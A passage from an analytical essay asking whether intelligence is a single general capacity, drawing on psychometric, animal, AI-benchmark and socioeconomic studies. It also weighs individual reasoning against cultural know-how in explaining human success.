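| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | about 5.2 |

IQ scores average 100, and about two thirds of people score within 15 points of that, so even the smallest gain would add up over several years. The designs have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that their results all go in the same direction.

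If schooling raised test scores by raising g, scores should rise on all the tests, and most on those with the highest g loadings. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, checked this with 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared three models, in which schooling acted only through g, both through g and directly on particular skills, or only on particular skills. The last model fitted best.

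A defender of a common cause can accept this. If I warm a thermometer with my hand, the reading goes up but the room gets no warmer. Schooling might similarly raise scores without changing whatever g reflects. The result is harder to explain by mutual help, because an improvement in some skills should have spread to the rest over sixty years, unless abilities help one another mainly in childhood. Nobody randomly assigned these Scots to leave school early or late, so the study can't fully separate the effects of school from those of later careers. But it does undermine the assumption that anything that raises IQ scores must be raising a single capacity.

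*A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits Inferred From Molecular Data*, by Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021), examined whether the genetic variants that go with higher scores on one cognitive test also tend to go with higher scores on others. It used seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between about 11,000 and about 332,000 people. The variants mostly did overlap in this way. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of about 58% of the genetic variation in test scores, but the figure ranged from 9% for one test to 95% for another.

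So the positive manifold isn't just a product of good schools and test-taking tricks. But shared genes are consistent with all four models. A variant could improve many of Thomson's elements at once, or improve memory alone and so help a child learn words. If people who are good with words often marry people who are good with numbers, their children will also tend to inherit both advantages, even if the genes involved are entirely different. The economist Robin Hanson suggests this as one explanation of the common factor in IQ. His other explanations are that mental abilities complement one another, and that people differ in some overall resource of brain chemistry. The last of these is a common cause, but a more mundane one than a special design that only clever brains have. Hanson sees little reason to believe in such a design.

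In other animals the pattern is much weaker. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different mental tasks. The average was 0.185, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.29. Poor measurement may explain some of the difference, since a hungry or frightened bird will do badly at a puzzle it could solve on another day. If only half the variation in each score reflected real ability, the true correlation would be about 0.37. Even so, a crow's success at one task is limited evidence that it will do well at another.

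### As real as strength

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten makes the question of causes look less urgent. He describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" covers countless claims about weights, wrestling and grip, which we don't bother to separate because nearly all of them will be true or false together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger is a worse question, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. If arm strength didn't predict grip strength, and neither helped predict who wins fights, we should stop using the word "strength".

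Alexander reports that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and that grip strength in one hand correlates at 0.76 with grip strength in the other. By his standard, "intelligence" is about as legitimate a word as "strength". The comparison may be a little generous to "intelligence", because students take both halves of the SAT on the same morning and in the same format, but the word would be useless only if the correlation were much lower. The argument doesn't depend on anything as definite as Jensen's mental speed, because health, age and schooling each affect many mental skills, just as health, age and hormones each affect many muscles.

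This seems a good defence of the word as a way to describe and compare people. It is less helpful to someone who wants to increase intelligence. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but a year of arm exercises won't make someone's legs stronger. We can't infer from correlations between people which other abilities will change when one does.

Hanson makes a similar point in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines a person who discovers a theory of betterness. She uses it to get better at her work and at attracting investors, then to improve the theory, and soon she owns the world. The story is silly because "better" mostly expresses what we want. We have no reason to expect better jokes, better sleep and better armies to share anything that someone could discover. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is nearly as broad, since it covers doing well at all mental tasks, and that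 stories about an intelligence explosion have the same flaw.

Mental abilities correlate, but this doesn't settle whether intelligence is one capacity. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines than cheap ones, so the features of cars correlate positively too (a "positive manifold"). A mechanic can't improve a car's overall quality directly, because it isn't a separate part, so he has to work on the brakes and the seats. But the manufacturer can improve nearly everything at once by spending more. Hanson is therefore right that a general factor needn't be located anywhere in the thing that has it, but that doesn't rule out something that raises many abilities together.

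Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list or weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give it a very different score. Humans seem generally intelligent partly because we test ourselves on things we can do. We can't detect electric fields in water, and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea.

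How much the choice of formula matters depends on the correlations. Suppose that we have ten tests and every pair correlates equally. One psychologist ranks everybody by the average of five of the tests and another uses the other five. This is how well their rankings would agree:

| Correlation between any two tests | Share of variation on the first component | Correlation between the two psychologists' averages |
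|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.185 (the average for animals) | 27% | 0.53 |
| 0.4 (plausible for people) | 46% | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.95 |

For people, then, the choice of tests matters less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest, and less still with longer sets of tests. They allow for this by saying that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Their argument is much stronger for comparisons between different kinds of things. A chess program can't find its way to city hall and a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move, so any ranking of the two depends on how much weight we give chess. Some comparisons remain easy. Einstein was better than a toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading, so no sensible set of weights would put the toddler ahead.

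Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a bizarre error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that we lack it. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has general intelligence, because skill at the test's puzzles, like skill at chess, is a fair guide to wider ability in people but may not be in machines.

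### One factor among machines

Researchers can check whether skills go together in machines by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as the mental tests. They nearly always find a strong positive manifold. Krakauer analysed 19 language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70%. The pattern seems to hold even for creativity, where *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models across six creative domains.

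These figures are higher than the human ones, but they don't show that machines have more of a general capacity than people do. Suppose that half the models in a sample are old and half are new, and that on each of two benchmarks the old ones average 40 points and the new ones 80, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Suppose also that, among models of the same age, scores on one benchmark don't predict scores on the other. Across the whole sample, the two benchmarks will still correlate at 0.8, because the new models are better at both. Psychologists would get a similarly misleading correlation if they tested children from 5 to 15 together, which is why they compare children of the same age.

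Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to measure how much of the correlation between benchmarks arises because later models are better at most things. He used July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a single model at one setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Release date alone predicted about half of the variation in the leading factor, and removing the trend over time reduced that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Improvement over time therefore doesn't explain all of the correlation between benchmarks.

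Models released in the same month still share much that could explain the rest. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and work to do well on the popular benchmarks. If a company collects more law exams, proofs and computer code in the same year, its next model may improve at all three for three separate reasons. Size also matters. Zhu describes an analysis by Kearns in which removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. The comparison with cars is quite close here, because a larger training budget can improve many abilities without any single part of the model being responsible.

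It is also unclear whether one number is enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 language models that found three factors, the largest of which was comprehension. Zhu's own results conflict. Four of his benchmarks imitated paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule he had set in advance. Yet when he hid one of these benchmarks and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one. Three factors were clearly better with the simpler statistical methods, which also gave the best predictions, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

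Krakauer thinks the general factor may already be breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the second figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically. Zhu's later, larger sample still had one dominant factor, but it mixed models of different ages, so it doesn't test Krakauer's claim.

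All these studies compare models with one another, so they don't conflict with the idea that AI has a strange mix of abilities. If every model is excellent at recalling facts but hopeless at some simple task with shapes, factor analysis can't detect the shared weakness, because it only picks up differences between models.

Oldenburg and colleagues describe how researchers read such results in opposite ways. They use "realism" for the view that intelligence is one universal capacity, measurable in every system. This is a much stronger claim than that intelligence is a natural property with effects. Realists in this sense see progress towards general intelligence when larger models improve smoothly across law, medicine and mathematics. Pluralists, who think there are many kinds of intelligence that no single scale can measure, see companies getting better at particular benchmarks. One pluralist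 comparison, from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, likens the realist reading to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists may take the jump as a sign of a new general ability, while pluralists reply that the scoring method can produce it. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its score rises much more, from about 11% to 60%. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously, but it only casts doubt on sudden jumps, since a general capacity could also grow gradually.

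Pluralism has its own difficulty, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking distances and directions, which works well on bare ground but badly in a forest, where an animal that remembers landmarks does better. If each animal is intelligent relative to its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The ant is also a problem for the universal view, because its defenders must specify the surroundings in which a method counts as best.

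With machines, researchers can do an experiment that would be impossible with children. They can train two copies of a model in the same way, give one a great deal of extra mathematics, and then test both on law and on finding faults in a plan. If the extra mathematics helps with everything, including tasks that contain no mathematics, that would be much better evidence of a shared capacity than another table of correlations.

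## Whether more intelligent people change more

To find out whether more intelligent people change more, researchers mostly test large numbers of people and wait to see what they do, because they can't make two copies of the farmer, give one extra intelligence and compare them. A test score is at best a rough measure of intelligence, and people with different scores also differ in other ways. But researchers can record a score before the achievements they want to explain, whereas a general's victories are themselves the achievements to be explained.

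### School, work and pay

The most useful summary for ordinary careers is a meta-analysis from 2007, which Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints as part of his thesis. He used only studies in which the intelligence test came before the success, and most of the data came from the United States. The row for test scores covers 84,828 people for education, 72,290 for occupation and 58,758 for income. These are the correlations, after correction for errors of measurement:

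| Predictor | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's intelligence test score | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| An index of the parents' status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| The person's school grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The correlation with income rises slightly, to 0.23, if we keep only test scores from before age 19 and incomes from after age 29. For comparison, the average correlation in social psychology is about 0.21.

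The obvious rival explanation is that well-off parents help their children both to do well on tests and to get good jobs. Strenze argues that this can't be the full explanation, because parents' status would then predict success better than test scores do, and it doesn't. I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because the index of parents' status covers their education, jobs and income, but not whether they read to their children or stayed together. Even if family background were a powerful cause of success and test scores only a side effect of it, such a crude index could easily predict success less well than a good test does.

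A correlation of 0.20 between test scores and income can seem negligible, because test scores then account for only 4% of the variation in income (0.20 squared is 0.04). Suppose that farmers' harvests have a standard deviation of 10 sacks of grain and correlate at 0.20 with test scores. A farmer who scores one standard deviation above average can expect 2 extra sacks. Soil, health, hail and everything else typically move her harvest up or down by about 9.8 sacks (the squares of 2 and 9.8 add up to about 100, the square of 10), so nobody could detect her advantage from the size of her harvest.

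But if 10,000 farmers all score that high, their advantages add up to 20,000 sacks. Their good and bad luck mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by only about 980 sacks. So a trait that barely helps predict one farmer's harvest can matter a great deal to a county's. This assumes that whatever the test measures causes the bigger harvests, and that the farmers' luck is independent, since the effects of a drought that hits everyone wouldn't cancel out.

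A weak correlation also matters more at the extremes. If test scores and incomes follow the usual bell-curve pattern with a correlation of 0.2, someone who scores two standard deviations above average has about a 2.5% chance of reaching the top 1% of incomes, compared with about 0.3% for someone two standard deviations below.

Income is still a poor measure of how much change somebody causes. If a bank has one well-paid post and the cleverest applicant gets it, her intelligence score helps to explain her salary, but the bank might have done almost as well with the runner-up. We need to know what people do once they have the job.

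Until recently, the standard figure for that was 0.53, from a 1984 review of 425 studies with 32,124 workers whose supervisors had rated their performance. Part of that figure came from a correction. Employers who hire high scorers end up with staff whose scores are fairly similar, and this hides some of the link between scores and performance, just as height would be little help in predicting who plays best in a team of very tall basketball players. So researchers adjust the correlation upwards. If it is 0.30 among the workers, and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the usual formula raises it to 0.43.

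In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that earlier reviewers had corrected their estimates too much. Many of the studies tested employees who had not been hired on the basis of that test, so there was little to correct. They conclude that the links between selection methods and performance are "considerably lower than previously thought". Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may predict performance better than cognitive tests do, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists. Other specialists object that leaving out the correction is also a judgement call, and that the new estimates don't account for differences in job complexity.

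A supervisor's rating is also an observer's opinion, and someone who holds the attribution view may suspect that quick talkers simply impress their bosses. Strenze lists results from other reviews that are less open to this suspicion. Test scores correlate at 0.38 with work samples, in which people carry out part of a job as a test. Leaders' scores correlate at 0.33 with how much their groups produce, but at only 0.17 with how their peers rate them. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them may not mean much, but high scorers can't only be making a good impression.

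### Brothers and sisters

Siblings usually grow up with the same parents in the same home, so if family background produced the whole link between intelligence scores and success, the sibling with the higher score should do no better than the other. *More than general intelligence*, a study of how abilities vary between occupations, cites three comparisons within families as evidence that general intelligence has a causal effect.

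The earliest of the three, by Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship in 1995, reanalysed the American data behind *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that IQ mattered more to people's success than their parents' status did. Korenman and Winship found that comparing siblings hardly changed the estimated effects of IQ on most adult outcomes. But they found that Herrnstein and Murray had measured family background badly, and that the family as a whole mattered at least as much as IQ.

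Siblings still differ in health, temperament and friends, and parents may spend more on the child who seems brighter. Comparing siblings can also make a real effect look too small. People's scores on a test and on a retest some months later correlate at about 0.83, so roughly 17% of the variation in scores is error. Subtracting one sibling's score from the other's removes much of the real variation, because siblings tend to be alike, but keeps the errors in both scores. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.45, about 31% of the variation in the differences between them is error.

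### Who becomes an inventor

Inventions are better evidence than salaries, because other people can use them. Most Finnish men take an ability test as part of their military service, and *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) matched these men's scores with their patents and census records. In this preliminary draft, education accounted for 81.7% of the variation in inventing that the model could explain, and IQ for 16.8%. Because inventing is so rare, the model probably explained only a small part of the total variation.

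This doesn't mean that education matters five times as much as intelligence, because the model holds education fixed. If intelligence helps people get engineering degrees and the degrees help them invent, such a model leaves out part of intelligence's effect. In the same way, the farmer's dam turns the valley green by filling the channel, so it would seem to make no difference if we compared only valleys with equally full channels. The 2017 version of the study, *The Social Origins of Inventors*, reported that IQ affected inventing both directly and through education. The link with IQ also held between brothers close in age.

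The men took the test after most of their schooling, and an extra year of school raises IQ scores, so some of what looks like an effect of intelligence may be an effect of school. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) describes the link as significant but relatively weak.

The Finnish data also show how much inventing depends on the family. In the 2017 version, a high score was associated with a larger increase in inventing if the man's father had a high income. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1.45 million Finns and found that parents' education explained much of why richer parents have more inventive children. For the United States, Agarwal and Gaule report a finding by Alex Bell and colleagues that children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median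 incomes.

A patent doesn't always change anything, and several people sometimes invent the same thing independently, so the world might have had the invention anyway. For individual men, though, there is fairly good evidence that test scores predict inventing, and the comparison of brothers makes it hard to attribute the whole link to their parents.

### Mathematicians from the Olympiad

Agarwal and Gaule studied people with much rarer abilities. They followed 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where national teams of teenagers try to solve six hard problems worth seven points each. They recorded who later took a doctorate in mathematics, published research or won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

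Even in this group, higher scorers achieved more. The average score was 16 out of 42. Among contestants from the same country, and allowing for the year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations by other mathematicians and a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate. A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher than another was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to take a doctorate. Only 22% of all contestants took one. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio is less reliable than the other figures because only about 0.2% of the contestants, nine or ten people, won a Fields Medal.

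These results have other possible explanations. A high score might give a teenager confidence or get her into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they can't test this directly. Someone who loves mathematics may also practise more for the Olympiad and be keener to make a career of it. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity for solving problems, and they leave open how much of it is innate and how much comes from practice.

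Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. (The published figures are 34% and 56%, but Agarwal and Gaule read these directly from logarithmic coefficients, which exaggerates large gaps.) Contestants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to take one at a leading department.

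Teenagers in poorer countries may train harder for the Olympiad, so that the same score reflects less ability. But they also tend to have worse training, which suggests that the same score reflects more ability. They may also enter the competition to get into a university and then choose a career that pays better. The medallists among them weren't noticeably more likely to turn up in other academic fields or in visible jobs in industry, though an online search can easily miss people. The simplest explanation is that they had worse universities and less money.

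If so, the gap is evidence against the idea that talented people will succeed anywhere, but it is compatible with talent being a real cause. To make a difference, a gifted teenager also needs teachers, books and a few years in which she doesn't have to earn a living.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had produced as much as equally talented contestants from rich ones, the whole group would have published 10% more and received 17% more citations. The gain for mathematics as a whole might be smaller. When many Russian mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, they displaced some Americans because university posts were limited.

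### Whether groups gain more than individuals

The economist Garett Jones thinks that studies of individuals miss most of what intelligence does. In *Hive Mind*, he describes a strong link between countries' average test scores and their average incomes, but only a modest one for individuals. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, summarises Jones's explanation that people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better, so everyone benefits from having clever neighbours. Patel adds the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Britain benefited greatly from having many people like him.

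A stronger correlation for groups isn't enough to show that intelligence matters more for them. In the harvest example, scores predict one farmer's harvest poorly but would predict the average harvest of a large county almost perfectly, because luck cancels out. Yet each farmer still gains only 2 sacks, and nobody gains anything from her neighbours. Jones has to show that the gain itself is larger for groups.

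In 2010, Jones and Joel Schneider found that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual. At that rate, differences in average IQ would account for only about a sixth of income inequality between countries, but the actual association between national IQ and national income is much stronger than that rate implies. They took this as a sign that cognitive skills matter more for groups than for individuals. That may be right, but the unexplained part could also come from anything else that rich countries have and poor ones lack.

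Jones's 2008 review of prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities provides some more direct evidence about cooperation. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. When students played repeatedly, they cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. Students at selective universities may also be richer, or expect to meet one another again, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

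Critics have attacked the national scores. Much of this research has used a collection that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries and guessed the averages of about a hundred others from those of neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small groups that didn't represent the country. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa. They put the average there at about 82, where Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70, and doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe. In his first chapter, Jones defends IQ tests as a "rough, imperfect measure" of general intelligence, but only in rich countries, where people are reasonably healthy and can expect a real education. A comparison of all countries includes many where this isn't true.

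Even if test scores were perfectly accurate, it would be hard to tell whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Average scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genes to explain. Better health and longer schooling probably contributed, and countries can afford more of both as they get richer. Factors other than intelligence can also make a country rich or poor. The people of North and South Korea were much alike when the two separated in 1945, but their incomes are now vastly different.

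The evidence for individuals is much better than the national data. Jones's spillovers are plausible, since the farmer's neighbours can copy her channel even if they couldn't have invented it. But I don't think we can estimate the size of such effects from the national data.

### What a test score records

A deflationist can accept nearly all these findings. A test score records how well somebody solved certain problems on a certain day. On the adverbial view, we would expect someone who solved those problems well to solve others well later, just as we expect a careful driver to be careful next year. The predictions also don't depend on which model of g is correct.

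Strenze describes a "credentialist explanation" that would fit the attribution view better. Colleges and employers choose people partly by their test scores, so a high score could help someone succeed regardless of what it measures. When he wrote, American colleges still relied heavily on the SAT and ACT, which both correlate strongly with IQ tests. Strenze found only one published study that tested this explanation statistically.

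If a clerk accidentally swapped two pupils' test scores and nobody noticed, their later careers could help show why scores are linked to success. On the credentialist explanation, scores matter because they get people into schools and jobs, so each pupil's career should follow the score on her file. If scores measure something about the pupils, their careers should follow the scores they really earned. The credentialist explanation could account for a good deal of the link with education and jobs. It is less convincing for mathematics, because a high Olympiad score may get someone a place at a good university, but it won't make her proofs valid.

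Realists can also cite measures that are nothing like a school exam. In one kind of experiment Jones describes, researchers flash a simple shape on a screen for shorter and shorter times, until the person can no longer tell which way it faces. People who need less time tend to have higher IQ scores. Brain size, measured by a scanner, also correlates modestly with IQ, and Jones points out that the scanner is unlikely to share whatever biases the tests have. These findings make it hard to argue that IQ scores reflect only schooling or teachers' approval. But good food and health in childhood might improve both the brain and the score, and recognising a shape quickly is a very different ability from knowing where to dig a channel.

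## Whether humans changed the world by intelligence or by shared know-how

Brothers who grew up in Finland could draw on much the same tools and ideas, so comparing them reveals little about how much shared know-how matters. The farmer, who credited her grandmother and her uncle, thought such know-how mattered a great deal. If most human achievements are like hers, humans may have changed the world mainly because they are good at learning from one another, and less because individuals are good at working things out.

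### A weak ape on the Moon

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that humans changed the world by intelligence. Five million years ago, he writes, predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and poisons, and no species won for good. Our ancestors had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. They had no metal tools, and their bodies couldn't produce enough heat to melt metal. An observer who knew only evolution would have expected them to need at least ten million years to fly across a continent, but their descendants have already left footprints on the Moon.

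He thinks people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of book learning. They say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that success also takes charisma. He replies that people had to invent guns, and that charisma depends on the brain too. He thinks people used "one trick", intelligence, to tame fire, cultivate wheat, build aeroplanes and cure smallpox.

The difference almost certainly lies mostly in our brains, since nothing else about our bodies would get us to the Moon. But besides working things out, brains let us talk, trust strangers and copy the way a neighbour ties knots. Yudkowsky takes the whole human being as his model of intelligence, so his "one trick" seems to include all these abilities, and few scientists would disagree with him if intelligence is meant that broadly. The dispute is over which of the abilities mattered most. *Humans, chimpanzees and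 other animals*, an online essay, points out that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives us a sample of one. Anything that we have and they lack could be the reason for our success.

Pinker (2010) takes the title of *The Cognitive Niche* from a term used by John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who proposed in 1987 that humans live by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. Nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences. If lions become faster over many generations, so do antelopes. But people can invent a trap in an afternoon, and the antelopes may need thousands of years to evolve a response.

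As an example, Pinker quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters look for a cloud of insects that gathers only at occupied burrows. They burn material from old termite nests at the entrance because it gives off thick smoke, look for smoke rising from the other exits, and seal those with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He then laid the same length of vine along the ground to mark the spot, and they found the armadillo on the next try.

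Pinker thinks the hunters had inherited some of this method and improvised the rest. He thinks language and cooperation contributed a lot to human success because they let people share what they know. If I give you a fish, I no longer have it, but if I teach you to fish, we can both do it. He also uses this account to answer Wallace, who thought early humans had more brain than they needed.

### Starving where others hunted

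In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic. To survive there, people had to know that caribou skins are best in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and how to sew waterproof boots with a needle that made holes narrower than the thread. A seal hunter had to find a breathing hole in the ice, cover most of it with snow, and wait, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the opening moved.

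In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the North West Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the men set out on foot, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men presumably had as much natural intelligence as the Netsilik and had two years to learn to live there. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

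The two crews were probably about equally intelligent, so know-how seems to explain their different fates. But the crews also differed in size. Amundsen had six companions, while about a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, but also describe the region as harsh and unproductive, even for the Arctic, and say that its people lived in small groups. Perhaps even skilled hunters could not have fed a hundred men there.

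The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and built snow houses without the long entrances that keep heat in. They remembered the tools but couldn't make them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow. So the tools had still been useful during those forty years, and the materials to make them must have been available. The survivors were very unlikely to have become less intelligent, although a smaller group would also contain fewer inventive people.

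We can also keep the teachers and change the learner. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and have failed. A chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka.

Boyd and colleagues also reply that chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, yet none of these animals lives in nearly as many habitats as we do. The ability to learn from others differs much more sharply between humans and other apes, so it is a better candidate for what sets us apart. However, there could also be a level of reasoning that only humans have reached and that suddenly opens up many more habitats.

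### When copying helps the whole group

Pinker thinks sharing discoveries makes them easier to learn, so everyone benefits. Boyd and colleagues reply that, in simple evolutionary models, easier learning doesn't make the group better off.

Suppose hunting the right way brings in 10 units of food, hunting the wrong way brings in nothing, and working out the right way uses up 3. People who work it out are left with 7. The first few people to copy them get the full 10, so copying spreads. But the animals sometimes change their habits. As more people copy, more of them copy other copiers, and their methods are more often out of date. When only 70% of copiers have the right method, copiers also average 7, and copying stops spreading. The whole group then averages 7, as it did before anyone copied.

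Copying benefits the group only if it does more than save effort. It can do this if people copy only when a problem is too hard for them to solve alone. They can also start with a good bow and improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. And they can copy whoever does best. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you can copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaits the sinew. You will get a better bow even if only the plaiting matters and neither of you knows that. Similarly, Fijian women protect themselves from toxins by avoiding certain sea creatures during pregnancy, though they disagree about why they should avoid them.

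The kayak keel in West Greenland came from both reasoning and luck. Hunters there couldn't fire guns from kayaks because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fixed a half-submerged plate to the stern, imitating a European rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and hid their crude versions under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the boats steady, and hunters improved them over the next fifty years. Nobody planned the most important step, but Reimer had identified the problem and tried two solutions, and the younger hunters had to notice that the hidden plates worked.

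Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, apply this argument to modern societies. They describe a connected population as a "collective brain" that innovates faster when it has more people and when ideas can travel between them, though too many connections can make everyone settle on the same mediocre solution. In one set of experiments they review, people learned to tie climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar software, then taught the next "generation". Some learners had more teachers than others, and by the last generation the worst performer with many teachers was better than the best performer with few.

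That is a large effect, since the learners differed in natural skill. But they were all human, so their abilities differed much less than those of a person and a chimpanzee. Henrich and Muthukrishna also report that patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after the railway arrived. This fits their theory, although railway companies may have preferred to build where business was already growing.

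### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If our speciality is learning from others, children should outperform them mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), comparing 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people.

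Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. In the physical tasks, they had to track a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two quantities, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, use a hint about where a reward was, or solve a problem after watching someone else solve it.

Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got between 33% and 36%. The percentages don't mean much on their own, because guessing could succeed on some tasks but not on others. But the pattern is strong evidence that humans don't start out with a uniform advantage.

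The comparison of children and apes is weaker evidence that apes are bad at social learning. The experimenter was always human, so only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. The children had also been using language for about a year. The gap might be smaller if the chimpanzees learned from other chimpanzees.

Age also makes the results harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children who matched them were still early in their development. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues think this is largely because children absorb their culture's knowledge, but general reasoning might also develop more in humans as they grow. Testing children once, at two and a half, can't separate these explanations.

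Pinker could also cite some of the physical results. The children beat both kinds of ape on the three causal tasks that required them to judge something before acting, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. The chimpanzees did better on the task that required using a tool.

Boyd and colleagues describe other experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some steps that plainly do nothing. Chimpanzees mostly leave those steps out, whereas children copy them all. The chimpanzees' approach is more efficient for a simple box, but a child learning to make a harpoon usually can't tell which steps matter, so it's safer to copy everything.

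### Improving a wheel without understanding it

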